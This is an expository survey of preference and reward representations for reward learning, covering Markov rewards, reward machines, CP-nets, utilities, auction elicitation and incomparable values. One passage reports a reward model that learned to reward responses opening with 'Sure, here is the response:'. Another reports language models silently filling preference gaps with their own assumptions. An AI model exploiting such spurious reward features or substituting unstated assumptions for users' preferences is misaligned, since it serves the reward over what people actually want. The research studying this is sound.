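Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this limit in general. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, an order over policies or an order over trajectories. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and must choose each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. The museum problem has the same structure, with days as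 states. In another example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

Abel and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it uses linear programming to look for a reward that makes them all equally good and better than any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. They applied it to random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks were inexpressible. The share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

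The counterexamples are not equally persuasive. In one, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) replies that such policies lead to the same outcomes, so there is no reason to prefer one to the other. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the museum example, where the traveller would notice the difference between the plans.

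Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three types of task that people may actually want to specify.

The first type has several objectives, each with its own reward, such as one for sightseeing and another for rest. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by their expected totals only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the totals. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes maximizing the lower total, putting one total strictly first, and maximizing one total once the other reaches a minimum. A traveller who wants to balance sightseeing and rest should rest today if they went sightseeing yesterday, but a Markov reward can't take yesterday into account unless the state records it.

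The second type involves risk. Someone may prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually represent this preference with a function that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. But applying the function to each step is different from applying it to the total. If two steps are worth 4 each, the square root of their total is about 2.8, while their separate square roots add up to 4. Skalse and Abate prove that no other change to the reward solves this. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return is a rescaled version of the other, plus a constant. The two rewards then rank gambles in the same order too, so changing the reward can't make an agent more cautious while keeping its ranking of guaranteed outcomes.

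The third type of task concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. For example, a traveller might want to be able to get home the same evening, whether or not they go. A developer who knew the timetable could penalize being in any place without a late train, but these penalties would be wrong if the timetable changed. Skalse and Abate prove that for each environment, some Markov reward expresses such a task, but that no single Markov reward expresses it in every environment unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

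These results assume that the reward must rank all policies correctly. If only the best policy matters, the problem nearly disappears, because any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. Skalse and Abate argue that the full order matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones too. They conclude that methods for learning a Markov reward from people's judgments often start from a wrong model of what people want.

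### Letting the reward depend on the past

The simplest remedy is to record more in the state, such as whether the traveller has already been to a museum. The assistant can then give +1 for a first visit and −1 for a second, and the four plans have the right values: 0, 1, 1 and 1 − 1 = 0.

Recording past events in the state requires the developer to know which ones matter, just as a GAI utility requires them to know which attributes interact. Tracking whether each of ten events has happened multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and without further assumptions, people would have to give feedback about every state. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards depending on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

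The feedback must also cover enough time. The assistant can learn that a second visit is unwelcome only from a plan that includes both visits, not from comparisons of single days. Similarly, the clips of one or two seconds that Christiano and colleagues used can't reveal a preference that depends on what happened a minute earlier.

A system can also try to learn what to record. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) assumes that a person watching a trajectory has a hidden state, such as their mood or their memory of what has happened so far, and that each new reward depends on it. The learner has to estimate the initial hidden state, how it changes, and the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists other attempts, including preference models that process the trajectory with a transformer,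 the type of network used in language models.

A reward machine is a more structured form of memory. It has a few internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives a reward for each move. For the museum, three states are enough: no visits, one visit, and two or more. The first visit earns +1, the second earns −1, and later visits earn nothing. The same three states are enough for a 20-day stay, even though it has more than a million possible museum plans. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express some orderings of policies that Markov rewards can't.

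If the assistant already knows the machine's states and the moves between them, it needs only a few answers to fill in the rewards. Learning the states and moves is harder. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) studies how to learn similar machines by asking for preferences and by proposing a complete machine for someone to correct, which is called an equivalence query. Few people could check a complete machine for mistakes, so Alanazi and colleagues' objection to equivalence queries for CP-nets seems to apply here too.

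The last option is to score the whole trajectory at once, so the score can depend on any interaction between earlier and later events. This can also make people's task clearer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare two complete robot trajectories, because short segments may come from different stages of a task and be hard to compare. They judge the pair on several aspects, such as speed and safety, and the robot learns to act according to the scores for each aspect.

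But a whole-trajectory score brings back the original problem of too many outcomes, and a single score at the end gives the agent little information about which of its steps were good. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that models made no progress on extremely hard mathematics problems when only the final answer earned a reward. The models did progress when they were rewarded for completing segments of the solution, but this required a reference solution for each problem. Fu and colleagues also warn that simpler ways of rewarding partial progress can lead a model to settle on a worse policy.

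## How do the representations compare on the same choices?

Suppose a booking has 20 yes-or-no attributes in a chain, as in the trip example, so that each attribute affects only the preference over the next. A table with a separate utility for every outcome has 1,048,576 entries. A CP-net needs 39 rules, one for the first attribute and two for each of the other 19. A GAI utility has 19 factors, one for each pair of neighbours, with four entries each, or 76 in total. Only 40 of these are free (one constant, 20 numbers for the attributes and 19 for the neighbouring pairs), because adding an amount to one factor and subtracting it from another that shares an attribute can leave the total utility unchanged.

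The CP-net and the GAI utility are therefore almost the same size, but the GAI utility takes more questions to fill in. Each rule in the CP-net takes one answer about a swap. Fixing the GAI utility's arbitrary zero and unit leaves 38 numbers to measure. Measuring each with lotteries takes about seven yes-or-no questions, or about 266 in total. If each attribute depended on the previous two, the CP-net would have 75 rules and the GAI utility would have 76 free numbers.

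There is no such count for a neural reward model. The number of answers it needs depends on which comparisons the training data contain and on what the network learned in pretraining. For the chain, the representations compare as follows:

| Representation | Size | Answers needed | What it can express | Finding the best outcome | Comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,048,576 entries | a rating or lottery for every outcome | any utility | check every entry | two look-ups |
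| CP-net | 39 rules | swaps | the better value of each attribute, given the one before | 20 look-ups | steps proportional to 20² = 400, possibly with no verdict |
| GAI utility | 76 entries, 40 free | lotteries, or comparisons with a model of errors | strength of preference and any interaction between neighbours | variable elimination with four-entry tables | add 19 entries for each |
| Neural reward model | no fixed count | comparisons of whole outcomes | almost any utility | no general shortcut | calculate two rewards |

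A chain is a favourable case for the CP-net. *CPMetric* notes that even finding the best outcome is NP-hard when the network has cycles. Comparing outcomes can also be harder if several directed paths link the same two attributes. When *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) appeared, nobody had established whether that problem is in NP.

These counts apply when we know that the preferences form a chain. Only experiments can show how well each representation works when the structure is unknown. Tests that compare CP-nets, lexicographic trees, GAI utilities and neural networks on the same rankings are hard to find, but researchers have compared structured and learned utilities in auctions and university course allocation.

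### Valuations that take few questions to learn

In a combinatorial auction, such as those governments use to sell radio spectrum licences, people bid on bundles of items. Each item is a yes-or-no attribute, because a bidder either gets it or doesn't. Some items are complements, worth more together than separately, such as a flight to Hawaii and a hotel there. Others are substitutes, such as flights to Hawaii and to the Bahamas on the same day.

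Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm (2003), in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, studied which valuations a program can learn exactly by asking what particular bundles are worth. In one class, called Toolbox DNF, groups of items each add a fixed value if the bundle contains the whole group. This is a GAI utility, and the program doesn't need to know the groups in advance. It starts with all the items and removes them one at a time, putting an item back if the value would otherwise fall to zero. The items that remain form one group. The program then subtracts that group's contribution from all answers and repeats. For 19 groups among 20 items, this takes fewer than 400 questions. Because every group must add a positive value, this class can represent complements but not substitutes.

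Another class can represent both. It builds a valuation from three operations: adding values, taking the highest value, and adding values only if none of them is zero. For example, a traveller choosing a holiday could value each destination at its best available flight plus its best available hotel, provided there is at least one of each, and then take the destination with the highest value. The number of questions grows with the square of the number of items if each item appears only once in the formula, but it can grow exponentially if items can appear twice.

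Real valuations may fit such a formula only roughly, and small departures from it can add up. For formulas that use only sums and maximums, Zinkevich and colleagues show that if the true values are always within $1 of some such formula, the learned value of a five-item bundle is off by less than $31.

A program can sometimes make a good choice without learning the whole valuation. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues give an example with two bidders, each satisfied by any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one bundle of exactly that size. With 20 items, finding the exception can take at least 167,960 questions, but about nine are enough to find the best way to divide the items. But they also prove that in some auctions the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the square root of the number of items, even if each bidder has only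 a short list of acceptable bundles.

### Learned valuations in auctions

For less restricted valuations, auction designers can fit a model to each bidder's answers and use it to choose the next questions. In a design by Brero and colleagues, the auctioneer first asks bidders to value some random bundles. A program fits the models, calculates which allocation would be best if the models were correct, and asks each bidder to value the bundle they would receive. It then updates the models and repeats. These models could represent interactions only between pairs of items, like a 2-additive GAI utility. Later versions used neural networks, which performed better.

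Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, added the assumption that an extra item never lowers a bundle's value, since a bidder can throw it away. Their networks have no negative weights, and each internal unit calculates

$$\varphi(z) = \min(1, \max(0, z)).$$

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the bidder gets the first and second item, and 0 otherwise. The unit $\varphi(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 only if the bidder gets both items, which suits a left and a right shoe. The unit $\varphi(x_1 + x_2)$ equals 1 if the bidder gets at least one item, which suits two flights on the same day. Weissteiner and colleagues prove that these networks can represent any valuation in which extra items never hurt and an empty bundle is worth nothing. Integer programming, a standard optimization method, can find the best allocation under the learned valuations.

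They compared several models in simulated spectrum auctions with 100 questions per bidder. The table shows the efficiency loss, which is the percentage by which the total value of the final allocation fell short of the best possible total:

| Simulated auction | Items | Monotone network | Plain network | Fourier model | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 30.3 |
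| Local synergies | 18 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 31.7 |
| Single region | 29 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 28.6 |
| Multiple regions | 98 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 48.8 |

In the first auction, only pairs of items interact. A 2-additive utility for 18 items has 171 free parameters, not counting the constant, yet both kinds of network found the best allocation every time within 56 questions per bidder. This fits Blum and colleagues' point that making a good choice can require knowing much less than the full valuation.

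The assumption about extra items helped most when there were few training examples, though not when there were almost none. For local bidders in the largest auction, the monotone network explained 83% of the variation in value between bundles after 100 training examples, compared with 49% for the plain network. After 300 examples, the figures were 94% and 87%. After ten, neither network predicted better than guessing the average.

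The Fourier model in *Fourier Analysis-based Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Weissteiner, Wendler and colleagues, 2020) represents a valuation as a weighted sum of patterns, one for each possible group of items. A pattern is +1 if the bundle contains an even number of the group's items and −1 if it contains an odd number. A valuation is sparse if most of its weights are zero, as they are for GAI utilities with small factors. The chain of 20 attributes has at most 40 nonzero weights, which correspond to the 40 free numbers.

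However, a valuation can be sparse without our knowing which weights matter. In an 18-item auction, 200 weights out of 262,144 were enough to reproduce every valuation exactly, but a method that questioned bidders directly needed 102,000 answers from each to find the 90 most important weights. Weissteiner, Wendler and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on a few answers and searched the network for the important weights. With 100 questions per bidder, this method achieved 99.97% of the highest possible total value, compared with 99.17% for an auction that used only networks. It also did better in a 98-item auction with 500 questions per bidder (96.6% compared with 95.3%), but there was no clear difference in the auction with local synergies.

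### Prices and values as questions

Most real auctions of this kind ask demand queries, such as "At these prices, which bundle would you buy?" In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023), a program learned from such answers and chose the next prices. This raised efficiency by up to about nine percentage points over the standard auction. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) then compared demand queries with value queries in *Prices, Bids, Values*.

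In one experiment, networks trained on 60 answers from a bidder in the largest simulated auction were tested on random bundles and on bundles the bidder would choose at some set of prices. A network trained on the values of random bundles explained 74% of the variation among random bundles, but only 20% among the bundles the bidder might choose, even after correcting for a constant error. After the same correction, a network trained on demand queries explained 83% and 76%, respectively. Without the correction, this second network predicted the values of the chosen bundles less accurately than guessing their average would, because choices reveal differences in value but not the overall level. Comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model have the same limitation.

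Combining 40 demand queries with 60 value queries reduced the efficiency loss in the largest auction to 4.8%, compared with 6.9% for 100 demand queries and 7.8% for 100 value queries. Starting with value queries lowered efficiency by up to five percentage points. Demand queries quickly show which bundles are worth considering, but Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions demand queries alone cannot achieve more than about half of the best possible total value, however many are asked.

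A question that is less likely to settle the matter immediately can be more useful if its answer makes clear what to ask next. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with one item and two bidders. The bidders value the item at 2 and 1, at 4 and 3, or at 6 and 5, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%. The auction ends when exactly one of them wants the item at the current price. A price of 5 has the best chance of ending it immediately, at 40%, but if neither bidder wants the item, two possibilities remain. A price of 3 has a 35% chance, but if it fails, the auctioneer can tell from the number of interested bidders which price will work next. The paper's reinforcement learning program learned to finish in 1.65 rounds on average. A Bayesian rule took 1.85, the same as always trying the likeliest price first.

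### Course schedules

Some business schools, including Wharton and Columbia, assign courses with a system called Course Match. Students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair of courses. A schedule's value is the sum of the numbers for the courses and pairs it contains, so students are in effect specifying a 2-additive GAI utility by hand.

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Budish and Kessler in which students choosing among 25 courses used little of what the reporting language could express. On average, they gave values to only half of the courses and entered 1.08 of the 300 possible adjustments for pairs of courses. More than half entered no adjustments. The students' preferences may have been nearly additive, or they may have found the interactions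 too difficult to report. About 16% would have preferred another schedule, so at least some of the reports were incomplete or wrong.

Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues propose a program that trains a monotone network on a student's entries, then has the student choose between pairs of schedules. They tested it on simulated students who made mistakes at the rates found in the experiment. Ten comparisons raised average utility by 7 to 11%, and the utility of the worst-off student by 17 to 29%. The program also helped simulated students with purely additive preferences, so some of the benefit comes from correcting mistakes rather than from representing interactions.

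### Language models as go-betweens

A student could describe what they want in a paragraph instead of answering comparisons. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave such descriptions to a language model, which answered about 300 comparisons on each student's behalf. A program then trained the student's monotone network on those answers. The resulting schedules were worth 19.3% more on average than those based on the Course Match entries alone, while 20 answers from the students themselves raised the value by 14.2%. The method improved the schedule for 74% of students and made it worse for the other 26%.

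The result depended heavily on how the researchers used the language model:

- When the model had to list each schedule's relevant features before choosing, it answered 72% of comparisons correctly. Without this step, accuracy was about 60% and the gain in value was only 3.3%, which was not statistically significant.
- Choosing comparisons according to the network's uncertainty gave a gain of 19.3%, while random comparisons gave 9.9%.
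- A training loss designed to tolerate wrong answers gave a gain of 19.3%, compared with 8.3% for the usual loss.

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues prove that if more than half of the answers are correct, a student's true values minimize the training loss. But when they replaced the language model with a simulated one that made random errors, 55% accuracy lowered the value of schedules by 14.2%, while 60% accuracy raised it by 4.3%. At 70% accuracy, the simulated model raised it by 26.5%, more than the real model did at 72%. The estimates are uncertain, but one possible reason is that the real model's errors were systematic. If it is wrong about which courses a student wants to combine, it will get many comparisons wrong in the same way.

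The main limitation is that the students were simulated. A language model wrote their descriptions from a full list of their utilities, including which courses were complements or substitutes. Real students who report only one interaction on a form may not mention many more in a paragraph. The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats, so it did not test what happens when students compete for seats.

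A language model could ask for what a description leaves out. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained one to do this for films. They started with complete profiles of people's tastes and removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. A larger model wrote a question to recover each piece, and the smaller model learned to ask that question when given the rest of the profile. It so learned to ask about genres before directors, and its questions recovered more of the profiles than before training.

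These tests also used simulated people. Recovering a person's profile is different from choosing a good film for them, because a question can fill a gap in the profile without affecting which film is best. Selecting questions by expected value of information or minimax regret avoids this problem, but requires a model of how the answers affect the value of each option.

### From auctions to reward learning

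Building in a correct assumption probably helps reward learning too, especially when feedback is scarce. But the assumption that more is never worse depends on being able to discard unwanted items. The traveller who prefers a seat by day cannot discard the bed, and a reader cannot easily ignore three unnecessary paragraphs. A reward model that could never penalize extra text would have a built-in length bias. Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues instead suggest discouraging negative weights but allowing them if the data strongly support them.

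The results also support asking about outcomes that the system is likely to choose. Models trained on random bundles poorly predicted the value of the bundles that bidders wanted. Collecting comparisons throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did for Pong, also helps focus the questions on likely choices.

In the auctions by Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues, the models are used only to choose questions, and the final allocation uses the values that bidders reported. A model's mistake can lead to a poor question, but it cannot make a bundle look more valuable than the bidder said it was. Reward learning usually lacks this safeguard, because the model's score directly shapes what the system does. The course-allocation experiments are closer to reward learning in this respect, since the trained network stands in for the student when the program chooses a schedule.

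Bidders also have reasons to misreport their values, since their answers affect what they get and pay. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) combines comparisons with payments that make honesty approximately the best strategy. People who label training data usually have less reason to lie or to think hard about each answer. A company buying licences worth millions can study 100 bundles carefully, while the contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues answered within seconds. The simulated bidders always reported their exact values, so the auction results don't show how well these methods would work with hurried answers.

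## Which kinds of value does each representation miss?

Suppose the traveller in the trip example also has values that are harder to represent than their preferences about transport, time and accommodation. They can't rank a holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona. They insist on arriving in time for their sister's wedding, however uncomfortable the journey. They feel that one problem can spoil a whole holiday. They worry about carbon emissions, which the booking form doesn't list. They also leave the last bed on a night train for someone else.

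A representation may miss some of a person's values because no choice of tables or weights can express them. It may miss others because filling in the right tables or weights takes too many answers, or because the usual questions seldom reveal them. More feedback can help only in the second case.

### Goods that a person cannot rank

The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. In general, if neither A nor B is better, and a slight improvement to A still doesn't make it better than B, then A and B aren't equally good.

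*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) also uses the milder case of the traveller's holiday. Lisbon is cheaper, but Barcelona has Gaudí's buildings, and the traveller can't rank the two. A €20 discount on Lisbon doesn't change that, although the traveller would prefer Lisbon with the discount to Lisbon without it. A utility or reward function has to give each option a number. Discounted Lisbon must score higher than full-price Lisbon, so Barcelona can tie with at most one of them. The function therefore ranks at least one pair that the traveller can't rank.

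Allowing for random errors doesn't solve this. Suppose the traveller takes the discount 95% of the time when both options are Lisbon, and picks at random whenever one option is Barcelona. If the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards put Barcelona halfway between the two Lisbon holidays. The fitted model predicts that the traveller takes the discount 79% of the time instead of 95%, and chooses the higher-reward option in each of the other two pairs 66% of the time instead of 50%. An assistant that books the option with the highest reward will choose discounted Lisbon over Barcelona every time.

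Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several replies:

- One career may really be better, or the two may be equal, but we don't know enough to tell.
- The logic of words like "better" may require any two things to be comparable.
- "Better" may be vague, like "bald", so that it is neither true nor false that one career is better.
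- The careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

*The small improvement argument* (2008) supports the third reply, claiming that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his proof relies on.

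Chang defends the fourth reply. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang holds that such a small difference between sculptors can't make one comparable with Mozart and the next incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Boot rejects this conclusion and thinks the small-improvement argument supports incomparability, as Raz believed.

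For a booking assistant, most of this dispute makes little difference. Whether the two cities are incomparable, vaguely related or on a par, a small discount shouldn't decide the choice. The reply from ignorance does matter, because if the person simply doesn't know which city is better, a single utility is the right target and more information would help to find it. Wang answers with Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. The choice would have remained hard even if the student could have predicted the consequences exactly. The argument is convincing for the student, but a few more facts about hotels might well settle the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona.

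As Wang points out, records of choices can't show whether someone who chose Lisbon already preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by thinking it over. Developers could offer a button for "I can't compare these", but Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty. Repeating the question with a small discount on one holiday would at least identify people who are indifferent, since they would take the discounted one.

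A CP-net can leave Lisbon and Barcelona unranked by having no row that compares them. No improving swap then changes the destination, so the CP-net doesn't rank even a free holiday in Lisbon above an overpriced one in Barcelona. It also doesn't record whether the traveller considered the two cities and couldn't rank them, or was never asked. The assistant should leave the choice to the traveller in the first case and ask in the second.

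Language models that interpret such preferences tend to fill the gaps with their own assumptions. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models, all since superseded, by giving them rankings of single items and asking them to compare bundles. When neither bundle was better item by item, all four nearly always chose the one with the best single item, even if it held only that item and the other held 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. In related tests, letting the models answer that there wasn't enough information helped one of them recognize pairs that the ranking couldn't settle, but led another to give this answer when the ranking did settle the question.

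### Several utilities instead of one

A set of utility functions can represent incomparability more precisely. The assistant treats one option as better than another only if every function in the set gives it a higher value. Wang proposes this for reward models, following Hájek and Rabinowicz, who call two options incommensurable when a person may reasonably prefer either.

Suppose Lisbon scores 6 for affordability and 3 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 3 and 6. The traveller thinks any weight on affordability between 45% and 55% is reasonable, with the rest on architecture. At 45%, Lisbon scores $0.45 \times 6 + 0.55 \times 3 = 4.35$ and Barcelona scores 4.65. At 55%, the scores swap, so the set of weights doesn't rank the cities. A small discount that raises Lisbon's affordability to 6.2 doesn't change this, because Lisbon still scores only 4.44 at 45%. If a larger discount raises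 it to 7, Lisbon wins at every weight in the range. The set can therefore represent the difference between a small improvement and a large one, which the CP-net can't.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends related representations, including rewards with several components and utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers.

The car-rental program that minimized regret also used a set of utilities, which shrank as answers ruled some out. If a traveller finds some goods incomparable, part of the set should remain after any number of questions, but the set doesn't show which part. That part is harder to identify with neural networks, because networks trained on the same comparisons also disagree for reasons unrelated to anyone's values, such as their pretraining. Wang hasn't tested the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive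 than using one model.

Gaps in preferences might also make an assistant exploitable. Since it objects to neither exchange, it could swap discounted Lisbon for Barcelona and then Barcelona for full-price Lisbon, and end up paying more for the same holiday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses the counterargument that agents with such gaps will tend to make advance commitments that fill them. For a single booking, remembering the rejected offers is enough. The counterargument is more relevant to agents that plan over long periods and can change how they will choose later.

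### Strict priorities

The traveller puts arriving in time for the wedding before any amount of comfort. The philosopher James Griffin calls this trumping, which means that any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. The resulting order is lexicographic, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous attributes. Suppose punctuality and comfort can each take any value from 0 to 1, and comfort matters only when punctuality is equal. At each level of punctuality, full comfort must have a higher utility than no comfort, so the two utilities bound an interval. These intervals can't overlap, because any gain in punctuality outweighs any gain in comfort. Each interval therefore contains a rational number that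 no other interval contains. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so there can't be a different rational number for every level of punctuality.

If attributes have finitely many values, even an additive utility can represent a strict order of priority among them, at least for outcomes that are certain. With three yes-or-no attributes (arriving on time, a bed and a quiet carriage), weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones. For 20 such attributes, the weights can double from 1 to 524,288.

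However, these weights are hard to learn under the Bradley-Terry model. If the most important attribute adds 5 to the reward, the model predicts that the traveller chooses its better value 99.3% of the time. The least important attribute then adds only about 0.00001, so the predicted chance for its better value is 50.0002%. Distinguishing this from a coin toss would take well over 100 billion comparisons.

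However, people with strict priorities can be just as careful about minor attributes. Suppose the traveller picks the better value in 95% of swaps for each of the three attributes. A model that learns only from swaps then gives each attribute a weight of 2.94. A late train with a bed and a quiet carriage scores 5.89, while a punctual train with neither scores 2.94, so the assistant chooses the late train and the traveller misses the wedding. Comparisons between punctuality and both comforts together would correct this, but the assistant must first identify that they are needed.

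The weights also give the wrong answer about risk. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the assistant would accept a drop of 50 percentage points in the chance of arriving on time in exchange for a bed and a quiet carriage, since it loses 2 points and gains 3. A weight of 3,000 on punctuality would limit the drop to a tenth of a percentage point, but no finite weight rules out such exchanges entirely. However, most travellers accept a slightly higher chance of delay for a more comfortable train, so a large finite weight may describe the traveller better than a strict priority does.

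A plain CP-net with these three attributes can't represent that punctuality outweighs both comforts together, but a lexicographic preference tree can, by putting punctuality at the root.

### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole needn't equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. His best-known example is someone appreciating a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness has little value by itself, but Moore thought the two together have great value.

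Shelly Kagan made a similar point about moral reasons in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988). Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in one feature and conclude that the feature matters in the same way everywhere. For example, killing seems worse than letting die in many pairs of cases. But if the person who would die is an unjust attacker, killing in self-defence may be no worse than letting them die. These comparisons are swaps, and generalizing from one assumes that the feature doesn't interact with the others.

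Neither example is a problem for a GAI utility, since a factor with two attributes can represent Moore's whole or Kagan's self-defence. The difficulty is the size of the interaction. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that a utility is a sum of terms over at most $p$ attributes exactly when it has no interaction among more than $p$ of them. For $n$ yes-or-no attributes, we can measure the interaction among all of them with

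$$\Delta = \sum_x (-1)^{b(x)}\, u(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the number of attributes with their second value in outcome $x$. A term that ignores some attribute contributes nothing. Outcomes come in pairs that differ only in that attribute, so the term is the same for both but counts once with a plus and once with a minus.

For the traveller's train trips, the interaction between time and accommodation is $10 - 8 - 6 + 7 = 3$. For the flights, it is $2 - 0 - 3 + 4 = 3$. The interaction among all three attributes is the difference between these two values, $3 - 3 = 0$, so factors with two attributes are enough.

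Suppose a holiday is worth 1 to the traveller if all 20 of its attributes go well, and 0 otherwise. Only one outcome has any value, so $\Delta$ is 1. Any GAI utility for this holiday needs a factor with all 20 attributes, which is a table of 1,048,576 entries. Zinkevich and colleagues' method can store the same utility as one group and one number because it assumes that value comes from complete groups, which a general GAI table doesn't assume.

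A neural reward model can also represent the value of the perfect holiday, but it is unlikely to learn it from random comparisons, because only about one pair in 524,288 includes that holiday. In a CP-net, the preference over one attribute can depend on the other 19, which takes a table of up to 524,288 rows. A CP-net still can't express Moore's claim, because it doesn't represent how much anything is worth.

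The usual defence of small factors is that most interactions involve only a few attributes. Grabisch and Labreuche instead concentrate on pairs because the general model quickly becomes too complex to use. The evidence that most interactions are small is limited. In tests by Herin and colleagues, interactions clearly mattered only for ratings of lecturers and job candidates, and in those cases larger groups helped much more than pairs. Small factors therefore seem a reasonable starting point for products, but may be less suitable for judgments about people, which are closer to Kagan's examples.

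### Attributes that nobody listed

If the booking form doesn't mention emissions, two trips that differ only in their emissions have the same description, and no CP-net or GAI utility based on that form can rank one above the other. The assistant may also attribute the effect of emissions to an attribute that is listed. If the traveller prefers trains because of their low emissions, the assistant learns "train over plane" and applies it equally to an electric train and a half-empty diesel one. More answers about the listed attributes make this rule seem better supported but don't reveal the reason for it.

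The missing attribute also makes the questions ambiguous. When the assistant asks whether the traveller prefers the train with everything else equal, it is unclear whether they should imagine that the plane's emissions are equally low. If they should, they may have no preference. Hansson's wife presumably knew which features of the tables to hold fixed, but with a form, only the listed attributes can be held fixed.

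A neural reward model takes a description in ordinary language as input, so it can respond to anything the description mentions or implies. This is an advantage because many things people care about are hard to list as features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of helpfulness, since judging whether an action helped someone requires working out what that person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. They think language models may approximate many such concepts from the way people write about them.

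The same flexibility means a reward model can learn to reward features that nobody wants. The standard reward model in the experiment by Yang and colleagues learned to reward responses that began with "Sure, here is the response:", which nobody would have listed as an attribute. Someone who reads a CP-net can notice that emissions are missing, but reading a network's weights doesn't show whether its reward depends on emissions. Developers can test this with pairs of trips that differ only in emissions, but they have to think of emissions first.

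### Choices that depend on the other options

The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite dinner guest who won't take the last apple from a fruit bowl, but would take an apple if there were two. The traveller does the same with beds. If several are left on the night train, they take one, but if only one is left, they take a seat. No single pair of numbers for "night train with a bed" and "night train with a seat" can produce both choices.

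We can restore a utility by treating "the last bed" as a separate value of accommodation. This always works in principle, but someone has to know which facts about the other options matter, and each one makes the tables larger. A neural reward model can consider the other options if the prompt lists them. But if labellers only choose between two responses, without seeing what else was available, we can't learn from their choices that the other options mattered.

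The standard model of choice rules out a related effect, in which a new option draws mostly from the options it resembles. When people choose among more than two options, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model makes each option's chance proportional to the exponential of its reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative chances of two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose someone is equally likely to take a train or a plane, and the railway adds a second, identical train. The model now gives each option a one-third chance, so the chance of travelling by train rises from a half to two thirds, when it would probably stay near a half. The same problem can arise when labellers rank several responses, some of which are nearly identical.

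### Preferences that form during questioning

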